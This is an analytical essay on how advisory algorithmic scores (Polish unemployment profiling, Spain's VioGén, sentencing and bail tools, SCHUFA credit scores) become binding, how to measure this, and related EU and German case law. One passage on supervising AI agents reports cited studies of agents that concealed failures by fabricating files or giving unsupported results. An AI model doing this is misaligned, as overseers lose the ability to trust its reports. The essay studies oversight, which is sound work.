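Staff who have no time to check an output have no basis for disagreeing with it. If every rejection needs a written reason, they may also accept outputs they have checked and think are wrong. Both effects can occur without the fear of blame that makes judges stricter before an election. Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in 100 of a profiling tool's results, although many clerks thought the tool was useless.

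### Accepting without examining

Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) defines authority by the behaviour of the person who accepts it. Someone accepts another person's authority, regardless of rank, when he lets that person's decision guide him without examining its merits himself. An executive who approves a secretary's choice of filing cabinets without reviewing it has accepted her authority. A caseworker who clicks "accept" on a score without opening the file has done much the same. The definition doesn't address whether she should have accepted the score.

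*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, shows why a sensible boss might defer to a subordinate. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, both try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss succeeds, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his interests overlap with hers. Real authority therefore goes to whoever has the information. The paper lists overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority.

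Suppose a caseworker receives 100 files a week and has 30 hours to deal with them. Examining a file properly takes an hour and a half, so she can examine only 20. She accepts the tool's recommendation on the other 80, which takes seconds per file. She has formal authority over all 100 files but exercises it on only 20.

Suppose that ten of the 100 recommendations are wrong, and that she spots every error in the files she examines. If she picks files at random, she will find two errors on average and let eight through. The office's records will show that she agreed with the tool 98% of the time. A manager could easily conclude that the tool is 98% accurate, when it is 90%.

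She can catch more errors by choosing which files to examine. If half the errors are in the 20 files that look odd at first glance, she will catch five. But if the office sends her only the files with high scores, she will catch claims the tool wrongly flagged but none that it wrongly cleared.

The comparison with Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is imperfect because a score has no interests of its own. The people who chose the score's weights and cutoffs have real authority over the other 80 files, though they may never see a file.

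### Five minutes per person

Polish job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe its 24-item questionnaire. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. The software then scored the answers and assigned the person to one of three profiles. About a third of unemployed people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

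Counsellors could change the profile. According to the labour ministry's figures, they did so in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. These figures are consistent because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so if each person was profiled once, 0.58% comes to one or two changes per counsellor. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a looser figure of below 4%.

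Counsellors had little time to form their own view. In one short-staffed office, an interview took about seven minutes and the office processed 60 to 70 people a day, or about seven to eight hours of interviews. Nationally, the average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most, or about 15 seconds for each required question. Some counsellors probably skipped questions they thought they could answer themselves.

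Accepting a result could also save time later, because counsellors met people in the second profile up to once a week and people in the third as rarely as twice a year. One counsellor called the less frequent meetings "a big plus" because they left more time for people she could help.

Trust in the software does not explain the low override rate. In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, argues that earlier research on over-reliance focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the work setting.

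The counsellors also had better grounds for disagreeing than they knew. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents showing that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, shares it had chosen in advance. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. Nobody had estimated people's chances of finding work, so a counsellor who rejected a result was not contradicting such an estimate. The ministry kept the scoring secret until a court ruled in 2016 that it was public information.

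### The cost of saying no

Counsellors had to type a justification only when they changed a profile. A small model shows the effect of such a rule. Let *q* be a counsellor's estimate of the probability that the algorithm's profile is wrong. Let *L* be the harm of either accepting a wrong profile or changing a correct one, and let *k* be the trouble of writing the justification.

Accepting the result has an expected loss of *q* × *L*, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *L* + *k*, so she will reject it when *q* is greater than 1/2 + *k* / (2*L*).

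Suppose *L* is 10. If rejecting a result adds no burden (*k* is 0), she rejects any result that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If *k* is 4, she has to be more than 70% sure that the result is wrong. If *k* is 10 or more, she never rejects a result, even when she is certain it is wrong.

Paperwork differs from the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of bail, which a judge incurs only if her departure from the advice turns out to be a mistake. A judge who is certain the advice is wrong expects no penalty, so she can still depart from it. Paperwork falls on every rejection, right or wrong, so it can deter even someone who has no doubt. That happens most easily when the decision seems minor to the person making it. *L* is the harm as the counsellor feels it, which may be much smaller than the harm to an unemployed person who loses access to training.

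If accepting a result took as much writing as rejecting it, the effort would be equal and the threshold would return to 50%. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend cases for immigration enforcement. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International, which had obtained official documents about the tool, reported that officials had to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office has defended the tool as a way of prioritising work that leaves a human responsible for each decision. That may be formally true, but officials who are short of time will still notice which answer takes longer. The reported rule is not evidence of how often officials agreed with the tool.

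Requiring reasons only from people who disagree does not always prevent disagreement. Kentucky's bail judges and the doctors in Medina had to give reasons for rejecting the advice, but they usually rejected it anyway. Giving a reason took them seconds, whereas in a Polish job centre, a five-minute written justification would have taken as long as an average interview.

### Changes that the ministry could see

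The Polish software also showed counsellors a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change of profile. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, counsellors were reluctant to make changes because writing a justification took time and the ministry might check it.

Extra work and fear of inspection can each discourage disagreement, although Poland combined them. Writing a justification takes time even if no one reads it, and people who expect an inspector to check the log can worry about an entry even when they don't have to write anything. The Polish figures can't show how much each contributed, because the same click triggered both.

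Local governments had run the job centres since 2000. The ministry did not employ the counsellors and could not directly tell local governments how to distribute help, but it controlled the software that all the centres used, so it could see what their staff did. The warning covered only changes to profiles, so a counsellor who accepted a wrong profile did not have to explain the decision.

Counsellors used much of their judgement in choosing which answers to tick, and the ministry could not see their reasons. For example, the questionnaire asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among its 22 answers. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the problem was only the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure the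 person ended up in the third profile, whatever the points added up to.

HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes three ways in which clerks used the tool. Many treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks who had learned which answers led to which profile could get the result they wanted without changing it afterwards. The share of changed profiles therefore understates their influence on the results, and the tool alone did not settle all of the 99.4% of cases in which clerks left the profile unchanged.

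This kind of influence is a poor substitute for open disagreement, because the ministry could not learn from it that the questionnaire was missing an answer, and clients could not challenge it without seeing which answers the counsellor had ticked. One man told the researchers that he had not been warned about the profiling and did not know which profile he had. People who know their result can object to it, which gives a busy official a reason to look again. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, called for a right of appeal. The government instead withdrew the tool in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

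### Spanish police and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers a list of questions about the case and a system called VioGén calculates her risk, which affects how much protection she gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time and give those with the highest an alarm button. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

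Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) repeats the figure and concludes that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their agency to the system. The figure doesn't establish this on its own, because careful officers would also keep the score in 95% of cases if it were right 95% of the time. Eticas could not measure the rate itself because it had no access to police data. It had offered the interior ministry a free internal audit, which never took place. It also writes at one point that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim. The share of people who make changes can differ greatly from the share of cases changed. In Poland, half of the counsellors had changed at least one profile, but they changed fewer than 1% of all profiles.

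Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* cites another researcher's suggestion that officers become less willing to question the risk score as their workload increases. Raising a score also commits the police to more protection, so an officer in a busy station who raises one probably creates work for colleagues. Women may be unable to prompt a second look, because only 35% knew their risk score, according to the audit.

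The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how police in Madrid accepted a low risk score for Lobna Hemid in 2022. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions about her case, the VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, got out the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

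One case cannot show that an officer without the software would have protected her. The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall, and the police cannot guard every woman who comes to them. But the power to raise scores is meant to protect women with low scores, and an officer can use it only if he looks beyond the answers he has just entered. The 2014 figure is also a poor guide to what officers do now, because the interior ministry introduced a second version of VioGén in 2025.

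### Losing the ability to disagree

Even someone with enough time and no paperwork may accept a wrong output because she can no longer tell that it is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she most needs to step in. If the caseworker with 100 files used to examine them all and now examines 20, she gets a fifth of the practice. Nobody seems to have measured whether Polish counsellors or Spanish officers became worse at assessing cases themselves.

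*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's point to people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and running code. An agent may ask its user for permission before some steps, so the user is trying to get a job done while also acting as the safeguard on it. It is a position paper that draws on other researchers' studies and doesn't report a new experiment.

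Approval fatigue occurs when people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, about as long as doing some of the work by hand. If the user checks 40 and approves the rest without checking them, she is in the same position as a caseworker who has time for only 20% of her files.

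The requests are also harder to judge than a single score. A reviewer may have to follow the agent's written reasoning, plan, tool use and results, all produced faster than she can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. These developers became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple problems.

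The shortcuts are sensible when the plan is accurate. But other studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found agents that concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss who approves a proposal knows that the subordinate has found a good project. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own summary lacks that assurance. She also has less to go on than the Polish counsellors, who could see and question the person they were assessing.

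The evidence that skills decline is less direct. Some of it comes from other uses of AI, including an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from checking an agent's work. Some consists of programmers describing their own boredom. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working.

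That difference makes supervision harder, but people may still be able to learn to do it. The argument about fatigue is stronger because it depends only on people receiving more requests than they have time to read.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Developers can use people's approvals as evidence of good work when they train the next version of a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewers will find even less to question. A job centre could have made a similar mistake without machine learning by taking its counsellors' silence as proof that the profiles were right.

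## How can one measure whether an advisory tool has become binding?

To measure whether an advisory tool has become binding, an organisation has to estimate how often the tool changes a decision. It then has to find out whether staff changed their decisions because they learned something from the tool or because disagreeing would have had bad consequences for them. A high agreement rate is not enough evidence, because staff might have made most of the same decisions without the tool. An override log, often the only record an organisation keeps, is not enough on its own to establish how often the tool changes decisions or why.

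### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Suppose a benefits office compares 100 decisions with its tool's recommendations and finds that 95 match. Because most claims are easy, the caseworkers would have matched the tool in 85 cases without seeing its recommendation. The tool could have changed only the other 15 decisions, and it changed 10 of them. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which people move to the tool's answer, is therefore two-thirds.

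Let *A* be the rate of agreement with the tool and *U* the rate at which the same people would have agreed unaided. If nobody moves away from the tool's answer after seeing it, then:

switch fraction = (*A* − *U*) / (1 − *U*) = (0.95 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.67

When officials agree with a tool in 95% of cases, its influence depends on how often they would have reached the same result without it. If they would have done so in 95% of cases, they never switched to the tool's result. If they would have done so in only 50%, they switched in 90% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Spanish police kept VioGén's automatic score in 95% of cases, but how often they would have given the same score unaided is unknown.

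Some people move away from a tool's advice, perhaps because they distrust it. If two of the 85 matching decisions had turned into disagreements, 12 of the other 15 caseworkers would have had to switch to reach 95 matches, a switch fraction of 80%. The simple formula therefore gives a minimum for the switch fraction.

Small differences in agreement can also hide large differences in switching. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants did three tasks with advice from several AI systems. When three systems gave the same answer, participants agreed with it 91%, 93% and 97% of the time, depending on the task, but the switch fractions were 56%, 63% and 84%. Solving the formula for unaided agreement gives roughly 80% in all three tasks.

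### Estimating what people would have done

Laboratory studies usually obtain the missing *U* by asking participants to decide before they see the advice, then letting them revise. For this design, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions in which the user switched to agree with the system, divided by the number in which the user initially disagreed with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used a design of this kind. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, mostly people with no training in the task.

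In most offices, the score is usually on the screen when the caseworker opens the file, so she never forms a first answer to record. Making her write one down before seeing the score would take time and might make her more attached to it. An office could instead hide the score in a random sample of cases, use decisions from before the tool arrived, or give some files to a colleague who cannot see the score. Each method gives an average for comparison but does not show which individual decisions the tool changed. Using older decisions also requires calculating what the tool would have recommended at the time, and the mix of cases may have changed since.

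When a tool gives a number instead of a yes or no, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice. Suppose a care coordinator would have planned a stay of 24 days, the software estimates 16, and she settles on 18. She has moved six of the eight days towards the estimate, a weight of 75%. A weight of 100% would mean she had adopted the estimate outright.

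### Why switching can be sensible

An office could have a switch fraction of two-thirds because the tool checks tax records that caseworkers can't see, and they welcome its help and change their minds. It could also have the same fraction because auditors open only the files that depart from the score, so caseworkers change their decisions without changing their minds.

People do switch to an adviser's answer for good reasons when no one is threatening them. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants who did not know how good their AI adviser was switched to its guess about equally often whether it was poor, middling or good. Participants who did know switched more often to the good one and less often to the poor one than those who did not.

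Even complete compliance can be reasonable. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. They estimated that people disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and gave up their own correct answer for the AI's 20% of the time when it was wrong.

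If the advice had settled every decision, both adoption figures would have been 100%. The participants were far below that, and they were somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Yet they would have been right more often if they had always taken the AI's answer. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, or 62%, whereas by Berger and colleagues' figures the participants ended up with the right answer in about 52%. Someone who cared only about accuracy, and was no better than they were at spotting the AI's mistakes, should therefore have switched every time, and her record would have been identical to that of someone required to follow the advice.

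To tell whether people are learning from a tool or obeying it, researchers have to vary something that would matter in only one of those cases.

### Changing the recommendation but not the information

One option is to test whether adding a recommended action to a prediction that people already have changes their decisions. It should have little effect on people who only want the information. The cleanest design shows everyone the estimated risk and also shows a random half the recommended action. Where randomisation isn't allowed, a cutoff comparison like Albright's in Kentucky can serve a similar purpose. It requires the underlying scores, the decisions and the date the recommendation began.

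Many such studies test only whether there is a jump at the cutoff, but how binding a recommendation is depends on the size of the jump. If a recommendation to hold payment settled every case, the share of claims held would jump to 100% at the cutoff. Kentucky's recommendation had a clear effect, but near the cutoff it changed fewer than one in ten of the decisions it could have changed, so its influence there was fairly weak.

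A cutoff comparison can mislead if staff know where the cutoff is. Polish counsellors chose their answers to put people in the profile they wanted. A caseworker who does the same will push the cases she cares about to one side of the cutoff, so the cases on each side are no longer alike. An unusual cluster of scores just short of the cutoff is a warning sign. The comparison also covers only borderline cases, where staff may be undecided and happy to follow the tool, so it is weak evidence of how they treat scores far from the cutoff.

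A recommendation always carries some information. A new judge who learns that the state advises release below 14 points may conclude that people below 14 are safer than she had thought. Researchers can reduce this problem by looking at cases where judges have nothing to learn from the recommendation, as Albright did with defendants who had no risk factors.

### A score that changes what people weigh

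The randomised display treats a bare prediction as only information. But Green and Chen (2021) found, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, that a risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk relative to a defendant's liberty or a poor family's need for a loan, even without a recommendation.

A score can raise the number of detentions by persuading people that a defendant is more dangerous or by making them less willing to tolerate the same danger. Green and Chen wanted to separate these effects, but asking participants to estimate the risk before deciding would have drawn everyone's attention to risk and spoiled the comparison. They therefore recruited 2,140 members of the public online and split them into four groups for each of two tasks, bail and government home-improvement loans. Some participants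 saw the algorithm's estimate and some did not. Within each of those groups, a quarter estimated the risk and the rest made decisions. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or loan applicant as a proxy for the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

In the loan task, seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. The lower estimates should have led to fewer rejections, but the rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw the score were warier at every level of perceived risk. When they thought an applicant had a 30% risk of default, they rejected the applicant 18.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for people who had not seen the score. Green and Chen's simulations suggest that if the score had changed only people's risk estimates,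 they would have rejected about 15% of applicants instead of 23%.

In the bail task, people who saw the score became more sensitive to differences in risk, detaining fewer defendants they thought safe and more they thought dangerous. In the simulations, this shift lowered detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score became more attentive to risk but expressed less support for basing decisions on it. A staff survey would therefore have missed the change. A switch fraction would have missed it too, because there was no recommendation to switch to. Comparing a score alone with a score plus a recommendation will also miss this effect, because both groups have seen the score.

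The decision-makers were lay people judging profiles on a screen, and the perceived risks came from other participants. Judges assess risk as part of their job and might react less. Still, the experiment shows that scores can't be sorted simply into information and commands. A caseworker whose priorities the score has shifted still acts on her own view of the case, so the score does not bind her in the sense used here, even though it has changed policy without anyone deciding that it should.

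### Following advice that is wrong

Someone who learns from a tool but also looks at the case should sometimes catch its mistakes, while someone who treats the output as settled will follow them. Measuring this requires data on the advice people saw, the advice they should have seen and what they then decided.

Errors on a paper worksheet created a natural experiment in Maryland's courts. Court staff use the worksheet to turn the facts of a case into a recommended sentence, which the judge is free to reject. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, found cases in which the recommendation did not fit the facts. Because these errors are unrelated to the judge's view of the defendant, a difference in the sentence can show the effect of the recommendation itself.

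Suppose the correct recommendation is four years, but a calculation error lowers it to three. If judges give four years on average when the calculation is correct and three in otherwise identical cases with the error, the whole error has passed through to the sentence. If they give three years and nine months in the cases with the error, a quarter of it has passed through.

Bushway and colleagues found that mistakes in the recommended sentences affected the sentences judges gave for drug and violent crimes. For violent crimes, judges seemed eager to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. If judges had treated the recommendations as binding, mistakes in either direction would have affected sentences equally. The low recommendations look more like permission, which would fit the Virginia judges who seem to have used low scores as cover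 for lenient sentences. The same asymmetry did not appear for drug and property offences, which are simpler and which courts see more often.

The sentencing guidelines seem to have had only a small effect on time served, because parole boards offset much of the guidelines' remaining effect. A researcher who looked only at judges' decisions would have overestimated how much the guidelines determined time in prison.

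Software errors allow a similar comparison. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for the staff who answer its child-abuse hotline and decide which calls to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20. If the part that predicted a child's removal from the home reached 18, the screen marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros in place of real records, so staff had seen some wrong scores.

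*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline where a glitch caused a risk tool to show staff some wrong scores. It compares the scores staff saw with recalculated ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it, probably because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. The tool was therefore not fully binding, although the word "mandatory" appeared on its screen. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, however, so the glitch is a better test of small errors than of large ones.

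Natural errors can mislead researchers because they are not spread evenly across cases. In Maryland, staff made fewer mistakes on common offences and after completing more worksheets, so the cases with errors differed from the rest in ways that could also affect the sentence. Researchers therefore have to compare cases of the same type.

An organisation can avoid this by planting errors at random. It would have to catch each error before it reached the defendant or claimant, and staff who found out would probably start checking more carefully than usual. Using closed files removes the danger to real people, but staff would then face no auditors or angry voters, and so much less of the pressure that may make the advice binding.

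Following a wrong recommendation does not prove that a judge felt bound by it, since she may not have noticed the error. Evidence that she had checked the recommendation, such as a note in the file or the time she spent on it, would help to distinguish automation bias from obedience.

### Whether private knowledge still counts

The most direct test of whether a tool has become binding is to compare cases with the same output and see whether what the person knows still affects the decision. Suppose 100 claims have a score of 16, and in 40 of them the caseworker has phoned the claimant and cleared up the problem, which is information the software cannot have. If she holds payment on 95% of the claims in both groups, her knowledge no longer affects the decision. If she holds payment on 95% of the unexplained claims but 30% of the others, it still does.

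The painkiller warnings based on patients' genes passed this test, because doctors overrode them far more often when they could see that a patient had taken such drugs before. In the hypothetical office, the data would be harder to get, because someone would have to record what the caseworker knew before she saw the score. If she writes her notes afterwards, she may leave out whatever does not fit her decision.

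If caseworkers follow the score equally often with and without information it lacks, that is strong evidence of binding force only if the information was worth acting on. A caseworker may sensibly ignore a vague hunch when the score has a good record. Once staff expect to follow the tool, they may also stop making the telephone calls that would give them such information. The researcher will then find no private knowledge to test, and the comparison will show nothing unusual even in an office where the score decides every case.

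Whether a tool is binding is a separate question from whether the people using it have good knowledge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those overrides still show that the judges were not bound, because a judge who overrides a tool for bad reasons is making her own decision.

### Who gets punished for departing

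Override logs, audit files, performance reviews and disciplinary records can be used to measure how often staff are penalised for departing from a tool's advice. That count is not enough, because some overrides are bad decisions that any manager should question. A better measure compares how often staff are penalised for following wrong advice with how often they are penalised for correctly rejecting it. If managers question staff about 1% of the wrong decisions that matched the tool and 8% of the right decisions that departed from it, they are penalising disagreement rather than error. Reviewers have to judge which decisions were wrong without seeing what the tool advised.

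If every coordinator believes that she will lose her job for keeping a patient too long, none will do it, and the disciplinary records will be empty even though the penalty works perfectly. Those who do depart from the tool's advice may be the most confident or the best protected, so their treatment is weak evidence of what the others fear. Changing the penalty is more informative than observing its level. A manager can drop the audit in a randomly chosen half of the offices and see whether departures rise there while the tool stays the same. The judicial elections that Angelova and colleagues studied were a rough version of this experiment.

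The log also misses disagreement that never becomes a formal override, as when Polish counsellors adjusted their answers or simply let a result stand.

### How the trial itself changes the answer

Even randomised display, which looks like the safest of these designs, may give results that depend on how often each person sees the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) cites the trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is missing from half of the cases, but rely on it once it appears in every file.

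Raji and Liu model this by letting a judge's responsiveness grow with the share of cases in which she sees the tool's score. Responsiveness is the probability that she follows the tool when she would otherwise have decided differently, which is another form of the switch fraction. Suppose it equals 20% plus 40% times that share. Her responsiveness is then 40% in a trial that shows the score in half the cases, and 60% when the court adopts the tool for every case. If the tool would detain a defendant she would release in 15 of every 100 cases, and never the reverse, showing the score will add six detentions per 100 scored cases in the trial but nine per 100 under the full policy.

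A trial can also overstate how closely a judge would follow the tool. If she has limited time or jail space, she may respond less to high-risk warnings as their number grows, so she would follow them more closely in a trial that shows her only half than she would if she saw them all. In a third version of the model, she responds less after seeing the tool make mistakes, which can happen only if she learns how the cases turned out.

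Raji and Liu tested the model by simulating several judges with case data from Dane County. Changing how the scores were assigned altered the tool's estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women but barely altered it for white men. Because the simulated judges follow the model's rules, these results show how wrong a trial could be, but not how wrong the Wisconsin trial was.

The remedy is to randomise by judge, so that some judges see the score in every case and others never see it. This matches how a court would use the tool. The trial needs a good number of judges, because with only two, researchers could mistake one judge's severity for the effect of the software.

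| Measure or test | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | How often decisions match the advice | Whether the tool changed any of them |
| Switch fraction | How often people give up their own answer for the tool's | Whether they were persuaded or pressured |
| New recommendation, same information | Whether the recommended action changes decisions | Whether people fear blame, respect the source or accept a default |
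| Wrong recommendation | Whether people follow advice that the facts do not support | Whether they noticed the mistake |
| Private knowledge, same score | Whether what a person knows still affects the outcome | Whether people have stopped looking for such knowledge |
| Penalties for departing | Whether managers treat correct departures worse than mistaken compliance | The force of a threat that nobody dares to test |
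| Randomising by judge instead of by case | How people respond when they see the tool in every case | The tool's effect, if only a few judges take part |

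## When does the law treat advice as a decision?

Some laws classify advice by how people use it, while others consider who formally has the last word. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can be a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even though a bank makes the final choice. An American appeals court had taken a similar view of government guidance in 2000. Under several newer statutes, the test is instead whether a person took part in the decision, which gives firms an incentive to appoint a reviewer who rarely changes anything.

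### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells companies estimates of how likely people are to pay what they owe. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what it had stored about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

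OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

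SCHUFA was in effect describing its score as advisory. According to Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, many companies had likewise believed that a human step at the end kept them outside Article 22. In OQ's case, a bank employee had made the final decision.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges went through the three conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
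2. It must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The bank employee's involvement did not change this result, because the judges examined the score and its weight, not who signed the refusal.

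They were also worried about a gap in protection, because two companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. People have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded that information from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given it to her because banks generally don't have it.

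The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by national law with suitable safeguards. Germany already had a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because it regulated only the use of scores, not their production.

### One score, two lenders

In the Verfassungsblog article, Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but thinks it will be hard to apply. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score of 85.96% to two lenders. One refuses everyone below 90%, while the other asks applicants below 90% for payslips and lends to half of them. Under the court's wording, SCHUFA has made a decision about the applicant in the first case but only supplied information in the second.

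SCHUFA must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it can't know how each lender will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use the same score in other ways. Genicot suggests that one solution is to treat every credit score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act comes close to this by requiring agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are used.

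The evidence behind the ruling was also thin. The finding that banks nearly always refuse applicants with low scores is a kind of agreement rate, and a bank might have refused many of the same people after seeing their income. The CJEU did not test this finding but took it from the Wiesbaden court, which had already assumed in its question that the lender draws strongly on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the judges did not presume that scores generally determine lending, and left national courts to decide this case by case.

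SCHUFA makes a prediction, and the bank turns it into a recommendation by choosing a cutoff such as 90%. The ruling makes SCHUFA responsible for an effect that depends on the bank's choice. This is defensible because only SCHUFA can explain why OQ scored 85.96%. A borrower who wants a full explanation also needs to hear from the bank, since only it can explain why that score was too low.

### What a borrower has to prove

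German courts disagreed about how to apply the test. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court presumed that a company that pays for scores lets them decisively influence its decisions, unless someone shows otherwise. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) describes a lower-court judgment that found SCHUFA's scoring did not breach Article 22. In OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the court refused to forbid scoring unless the claimant could point to a decision that rested decisively on the score.

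On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, addressed the question of proof in the cases of four people who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026) reports that in 2023 SCHUFA had sent them tables listing their scores, rating grades, estimated probabilities of payment and the types of data it had used. The higher regional court in Dresden ruled that SCHUFA had to explain more. The federal judges set those rulings aside, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the Dresden court must now hear the cases again.

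The federal judges held that SCHUFA owes this fuller explanation only to borrowers who prove that their score was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. But Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, explains that the judges made the first step of this proof easy. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that SCHUFA does not have to provide anything more for now, but that the judgment strengthened consumers' position on proof.

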